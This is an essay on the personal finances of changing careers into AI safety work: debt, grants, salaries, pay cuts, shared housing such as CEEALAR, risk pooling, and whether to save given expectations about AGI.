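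None of this makes a person worse at AI safety. Two applicants may have the same skills and prospects, but only one may be able to afford to fail. In a 2026 comment on the web designer's account, another person attempting the move wondered whether the field was selecting people who could afford long periods of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of the commenter's career mentors was leaving because of family obligations and the need to earn money.

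A reply suggested that some of this selection might be appropriate, since the field depends on a few donors and its jobs are insecure. An employer might reasonably want staff who can cope with that. But coping well with uncertainty is different from having wealthy parents, and choosing people for their savings shrinks the pool of talent. If a few people are vastly better than everyone else, the field could lose a great deal by missing one of them.

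Research on student debt provides stronger evidence that money affects who takes low-paid work. *Constrained After College* (Rothstein and Rouse, 2007; final version 2011) studied a highly selective American university that replaced student loans with grants. Students who needed aid in the classes of 1999 to 2001 graduated with about $15,500 of debt on average, compared with about $3,400 in the classes of 2005 and 2006. The study compared students with similar family finances before and after the change, and used students who didn't receive aid to account for changes in the economy.

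An extra $10,000 of debt made graduates 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to take a job in a nonprofit, government or education. Only about 17% took such jobs to begin with, so this is a drop of roughly a third. Tomlinson (2018), in *A focus on schools*, reports that Rothstein called the change "surprisingly large". Much of the drop was in education jobs. Graduates with $10,000 more debt also chose jobs that paid about $2,000 a year more, though this estimate was less certain. Repaying that debt would take only about $1,380 a year.

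Fewer loans also made these students richer, so it's hard to tell from the study whether graduates were short of cash or disliked owing money. Rothstein and Rouse lean towards a shortage of cash. Students with more debt were just as likely to pledge donations to the university before they graduated, but seemed less likely to give afterwards, as if they hadn't foreseen how tight money would be.

*Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (Field, 2009) describes an experiment at New York University's law school that separated the two explanations more cleanly. The school used a lottery to assign admitted students one of two aid packages of equal value. Some students took out loans, which the school would repay if they worked in public interest law. The school paid the others' tuition, but they had to reimburse it if they didn't go into that work. The students whose tuition was paid entered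 public interest law at a rate more than a third higher. Some people therefore seem to avoid low-paid work because they dislike being in debt, even when the debt wouldn't leave them any poorer.

Both studies looked at students at elite institutions. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Does Debt Affect Career Choice?* questions whether the first result applies more widely. The consultancy asked students to choose between pairs of job features, such as high pay and fulfilling work, and found little sign that those with loans cared more about pay. It noted that borrowers' priorities might change once they started repaying. Rothstein and Rouse expect debt to matter at least as much for typical graduates, who earn less and whose parents have less money to lend them.

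The graduates in these studies were choosing between paid jobs. Someone who leaves work to study AI safety has to make loan payments without a salary, so debt probably discourages them more, though neither study tested this. Because of those payments, a person with both debts and savings may gain more freedom by paying off a loan than by saving the same amount, provided they keep enough cash for emergencies.

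## How grants, salaries and expected AI progress change the need for savings

Instead of relying on their own savings to change careers, people can have a funder cover their living costs, find an employer who pays them properly from the start, or share the risk with a group. Funders can help much more now than when Todd and Raemon were urging people to save. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

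AI safety funding may grow further once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Nan Ransohoff estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could then give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If only 1% of the lower figure went to AI safety, the field would gain $370 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient gave in 2025.

But funders don't have enough staff to decide who gets the money. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year. A former grantmaker there estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work full time, and remembered promising applications that Coefficient had rejected or answered late because nobody had time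 to assess them.

### Which work still pays badly

Safety research at a large AI company is no longer low-paid work. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated median salaries of about $200,000 at Google DeepMind, $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic. These are rough guesses from around 2023, but all three are far above what most people need to live on. Someone who gets such a job can quickly rebuild any savings they spent on getting it.

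Nonprofits and governments usually pay less. Kaufman earned $145,000 at a biosecurity project, about a fifth of his Google pay but still several times what most people in these discussions live on. 80,000 Hours points out that when governments set up AI safety institutes, they had to find people who would choose public service over lucrative corporate jobs.

The worst-paid work is mostly what people do before they have a job: studying, independent research, unpaid projects and the first months of a new organisation. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many people at this stage, had a median AI safety grant of $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, which mostly funded organisations. Before tax, $25,000 would last about eight months for a person who spends $3,000 a month, or about a year for someone who spends $2,000.

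### The FTX collapse

For a few months in 2022, money seemed easy to get. FTX launched its Future Fund that February, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund had given AI safety projects about $32 million by August. In *Consider Earning Less*, ElliotJDavies (2023) recalled that people in the movement felt pressure to be more ambitious and to earn more. They discussed whether to save time by ordering food or buying a new laptop, and higher salaries seemed to be the answer.

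The spending made some people uneasy. One person on their way to a conference in Washington caught themselves thinking that the price of an Uber didn't matter because the movement would pay. By their estimate, $200 given to the best charities could save a year of someone's life, so the half hour saved by a $50 ride would have to be worth three months of life. They accepted that some people's work might be that valuable, but worried that the same reasoning could excuse almost any luxury. A recent graduate replied that their friends in homeless services and union organising had seen the flights and the expensive office, and decided that the movement's students weren't really trying to do good.

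FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Many people who had received their grants after 11 August had to return the money to the bankrupt company.

Suppose a researcher received $48,000 that September to live on for a year. By the end of November they would have spent $12,000. If they then had to return the whole grant, they could hand back the remaining $36,000, but they would still owe $12,000 and have no income. They could pay this from savings and look for work, but if they had given up a job and were relying on the grant alone for the year, they would be in debt.

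Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost FTX funding to apply to it instead, which made the field even more dependent on one donor. Open Philanthropy provided well over half of all AI safety funding up to 2024. Applying to several funders also gives less protection than it appears to, because about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

People can lose their funding even if their funder survives. Good Ventures, Coefficient's main donor, has stopped paying for some of the areas Coefficient used to support. Newer donors from AI companies will add some variety to the sources of funding, but much of their wealth depends on the AI industry. If AI companies lost most of their value, grants and salaries in AI safety could fall at the same time.

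### What a grant leaves uncovered

A person living on a grant is essentially a freelancer. Before FTX collapsed, someone in mid-career asked grant recipients how they handled tax, health insurance, disability cover and pensions, and whether anyone expected to live on grants for a whole career. The person asking thought a one-year grant might suit a new graduate but doubted it could support a family.

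Employers typically spend about 30% on top of salary for payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement benefits, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. By that measure, a $50,000 grant is worth about as much as a $38,500 salary. The comparison is rough because tax rules and health care prices vary by country, but grant applicants should include these costs in their budgets.

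Researchers who live on grants also need money for the time between them. If a researcher waits three months after each one-year grant for the next to arrive, every grant has to last 15 months. At $3,000 a month, each gap costs $9,000. Some grants aren't renewed. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they had tried to warn people that their work wasn't going well, but those people were still shocked when the money stopped.

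A transition grant pays someone's living costs while they train or look for a new role, so trying to change roles costs them less. In MacKinlay's model, Alice loses $50,000 for each year of searching. If a grant replaced $30,000 of that, her break-even chance per application would fall from 1.4% to about 0.6%.

It also gives her evidence about her chances. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be a strong candidate or a weak one, and that a funder supports 60% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones. She should raise her estimate of the chance that she is strong from 50% to 75% if she gets the grant, and lower it to 33% if she doesn't.

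Now suppose the funder has so few staff that it can support only half as many people of each kind. Getting a grant is as encouraging as before, but after a rejection Alice should still give herself a 44% chance. A rejection is therefore less informative when the funder is short-staffed, and she should ask for the reason if she can.

### Work that funders don't yet understand

Funders like plans they can judge and people with a track record. *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP, 2025) argues that this is sensible but misses many capable people, such as researchers with unusual ideas and career changers with few credentials. Some never apply because they expect to be turned down. CEEALAR houses such people and was asking for donations, so it had a reason to stress the problem. But Sentinel's founder also used savings to start before convincing any funder, and MATS,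 which now trains around 100 people at a time, was a side project of some Stanford students when Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019.

A few months of savings also let people turn down a job offer while they wait to hear about a grant. Some applicants have offers that won't stay open, and 80,000 Hours reports that a reply one week sooner can change whether they take the grant or the job. For example, Coefficient gave early funding to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and the grantmaker Catherine Brewer thought the grant would probably not have happened if Coefficient had been slower.

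People with savings can also disagree with their funders more easily. Grantmakers find that applicants sometimes treat a passing suggestion as a condition and change their plans to fit it. A researcher who could live for a year without the grant has less reason to do this.

80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers that other funders may already have passed over a proposal for good reasons. Someone living on savings doesn't need anybody's approval, so they can spend a year on a project that several experienced people would have advised against. They should still show the plan to funders, even if they don't need the money.

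### Taking less pay than the job offers

People can also make direct work less expensive for funders by accepting a lower salary. In July 2023, when money was short after FTX's collapse, ElliotJDavies suggested that people in donor-funded jobs consider asking for less. Salaries hadn't fallen with funding, so good projects were going unfunded and some organisations were likely to make redundancies. In Germany, workers often accept shorter hours in a downturn so that their employer can avoid layoffs. ElliotJDavies planned to drop to the minimum wage that October, but advised against a pay cut for anyone who would face hardship or become much less productive as a result.

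The commenter lincolnq thought pay cuts made sense in some cases, but that anyone with even a small chance of resenting the decision later should probably not take one. Another commenter, harfe, pointed out that people could keep their full pay and donate the difference to a better organisation than their employer.

Tax makes this second option more expensive. The commenter Jason estimated that an American who earns money and then donates it generally loses 20% to 42% to tax. Out of $10,000 of pay, between $5,800 and $8,000 would reach the charity, while a pay cut would leave the whole $10,000 with the employer. For the donation to match the pay cut, the charity would have to do about 1.25 to 1.7 times as much good with each dollar as the employer. harfe thought the best organisations might easily beat that.

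Jason also noticed that a pay cut can distort layoffs. If one employee takes half pay, their employer saves little by dismissing them and may dismiss a better colleague on full pay instead. Organisations can also come to depend on the cheap employee. Giving What We Can lets staff give up part of their salary but still budgets for the full amount, in case it has to hire a replacement at the normal rate.

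Even voluntary pay cuts work best for people who have savings, a partner with a good income or no children. If employers came to expect these cuts, people without those advantages would stop applying. Luke Freeman of Giving What We Can wrote that staff there had always suggested the cuts themselves, and thought it would be a problem if the organisation expected them.

The case for pay cuts was also stronger in 2023 than it is now. When Coefficient has more money than its staff can give away, an organisation it already supports may gain little from an employee taking a pay cut. The employee could do more by keeping the money as runway or giving it to a project that funders have overlooked. At an organisation that can't raise enough, a temporary cut may still save someone's job.

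### Sharing the cost and the risk

CEEALAR (the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research) has tried to lower the cost of supporting people while they do this kind of work. It opened in 2018 in a former hotel in Blackpool, in north-west England, and many people still call it the EA Hotel. In an early fundraiser, it budgeted £6,000 per resident per year, with about 20 residents. Its planned budget for 2026 was £270,000, or about £13,500 per resident, though part of that was for new programmes such as a three-month AI safety fellowship.

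CEEALAR gives residents a room, a workspace and company at its hotel. New arrivals come for a short stay and have to show evidence of progress to extend it, so staff take less risk on each person than a funder who pays for a whole year upfront. CEEALAR's best-known success is probably ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps. The organisers of ML4Good's UK project met at the hotel, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation.

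On Colbourn's page for the same appeal, an operations manager estimated that at least half of about 200 past guests were still working on the movement's causes, and that at least a third of those, about 33 people, could not have started or continued without CEEALAR. Roughly ten had what the manager considered high-impact jobs, such as an engineering post at DeepMind. These were rough guesses by someone raising money, and nobody had tracked similar people who didn't stay there. The manager also admitted that burnout had been a problem among the staff.

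CEEALAR has struggled to build financial reserves. CEEALAR (2024) thanked visiting groups for choosing it "despite our uncertain future". By November 2025 it had about four months of money left and needed £30,000 to repair a roof at risk of collapse. Its fundraising appeal gave a 2026 shortfall of £330,000 but a budget of only £270,000, so the figures don't agree. CEEALAR was still inviting applications on its website in April 2026, after the four months would have run out. Residents are shielded from these money problems while the hotel stays open, but if it closed they could lose their home, workspace and support at once.

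After FTX collapsed, people proposed other ways to share costs, such as having a housemate with a well-paid job support several researchers in the same cheap house. One group set up Cavendish Labs in rural Vermont, partly inspired by CEEALAR.

In his 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd suggested pooling the risk instead. Suppose four people each have a one in four chance of losing their job in the next year, and each would need $20,000 if that happened. Alone, each would have to save $20,000. If they each put $5,000 into a common pot, it will hold enough for one person, and on average one person will need it.

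But a pot that covers only the average need will often be too small. If the four lose their jobs independently, there is a 32% chance that nobody will need the money, a 42% chance that exactly one person will, and a 26% chance that at least two will, which is more than the pot can cover. If they each put in $10,000, half of what each would have to save alone, the pot covers two people and falls short only about 5% of the time. With 20 members, $8,000 each would be enough about 96% of the time.

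These figures depend on people losing their jobs for unrelated reasons. If all four worked for organisations with the same funder, they might all lose their jobs in the same month, and $20,000 would help only one of them. A pool would protect AI safety researchers better if most of its members worked in other fields. Todd also recognised that somebody would have to decide who deserved a payout and who was freeloading. Commercial insurers already do this, but they charge more to make a profit.

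### Saving when AI may replace paid work

Many people in AI safety expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as an educated person, within a decade or so. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, advises people to save heavily in case wages collapse. Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, expects average wages to rise before they fall, though, because automation will create a lot of wealth and make the remaining human skills more valuable. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a rough one in three chance that wages will fall below what people need to survive within 20 years.

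Average income can rise with AI progress even as some people lose their jobs. Many people who hope to move into AI safety are software engineers, and AI may replace much of their work early, so they have good reason to save while their pay is high.

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) gives the opposite advice, such as taking the family trip to Italy now. If AGI goes well, people will be so much richer that the money would add little to their lives in 2040, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. The writer thinks people in their thirties or younger should usually spend a dollar today rather than keep it until after 2050.

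The savings advice in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* is aimed at people saving for a retirement that looks like today's. One commenter objected that shares might rise enormously during an AI boom, so $1,000 invested now could buy far more later, and added that they most wanted to buy free time. The writer replied that such returns were unlikely for most people, and that governments might limit what the owners of capital could do with it. The writer still supported emergency savings and agreed that money can give people more freedom in the near term.

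The advice to spend now is therefore mainly an argument against pensions. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* contains a similar disagreement. One person saw little point in saving for a retirement more than ten years away, while another suggested buying shares in AI companies. Someone who agrees with the first person could use the money to build runway instead. Going without a pension can halve the time it takes to save for a year off, as calculated earlier. If AGI takes longer than they expect and they never use the runway, they can still retire on it, though they may have given up tax relief and employer contributions.

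It is harder to say how much they need to save. In the discussion of Levin's savings target, a commenter pointed out that six months of expenses suited the economy of the last hundred years. If AI takes over much office work, people may be out of a job for far longer. The commenter found it hard to reconcile a very risky future with the idea that a modest sum would make anyone secure.

No ordinary runway would solve this, because living on $2,000 a month forever at a 4% return would require $600,000. Another commenter replied that shares would probably rise sharply in many of these scenarios, so people who owned some might do well. But if the AI boom ended in a crash, a saver who held shares could lose their job and much of their money at the same time. For that reason, people usually keep emergency savings in cash or short-term bonds.

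Short timelines also leave less time to save. The writer who recommends the Italy trip thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive before 2030. Someone who takes home $5,000 a month, spends $4,000 and starts saving in December 2026 would need until the end of 2030 to save enough for a year off. If they could live on $2,000 a month, they would finish in August 2027. If they can't cut their spending that far, they would do better to apply for a grant now or start with one day a week of safety work.
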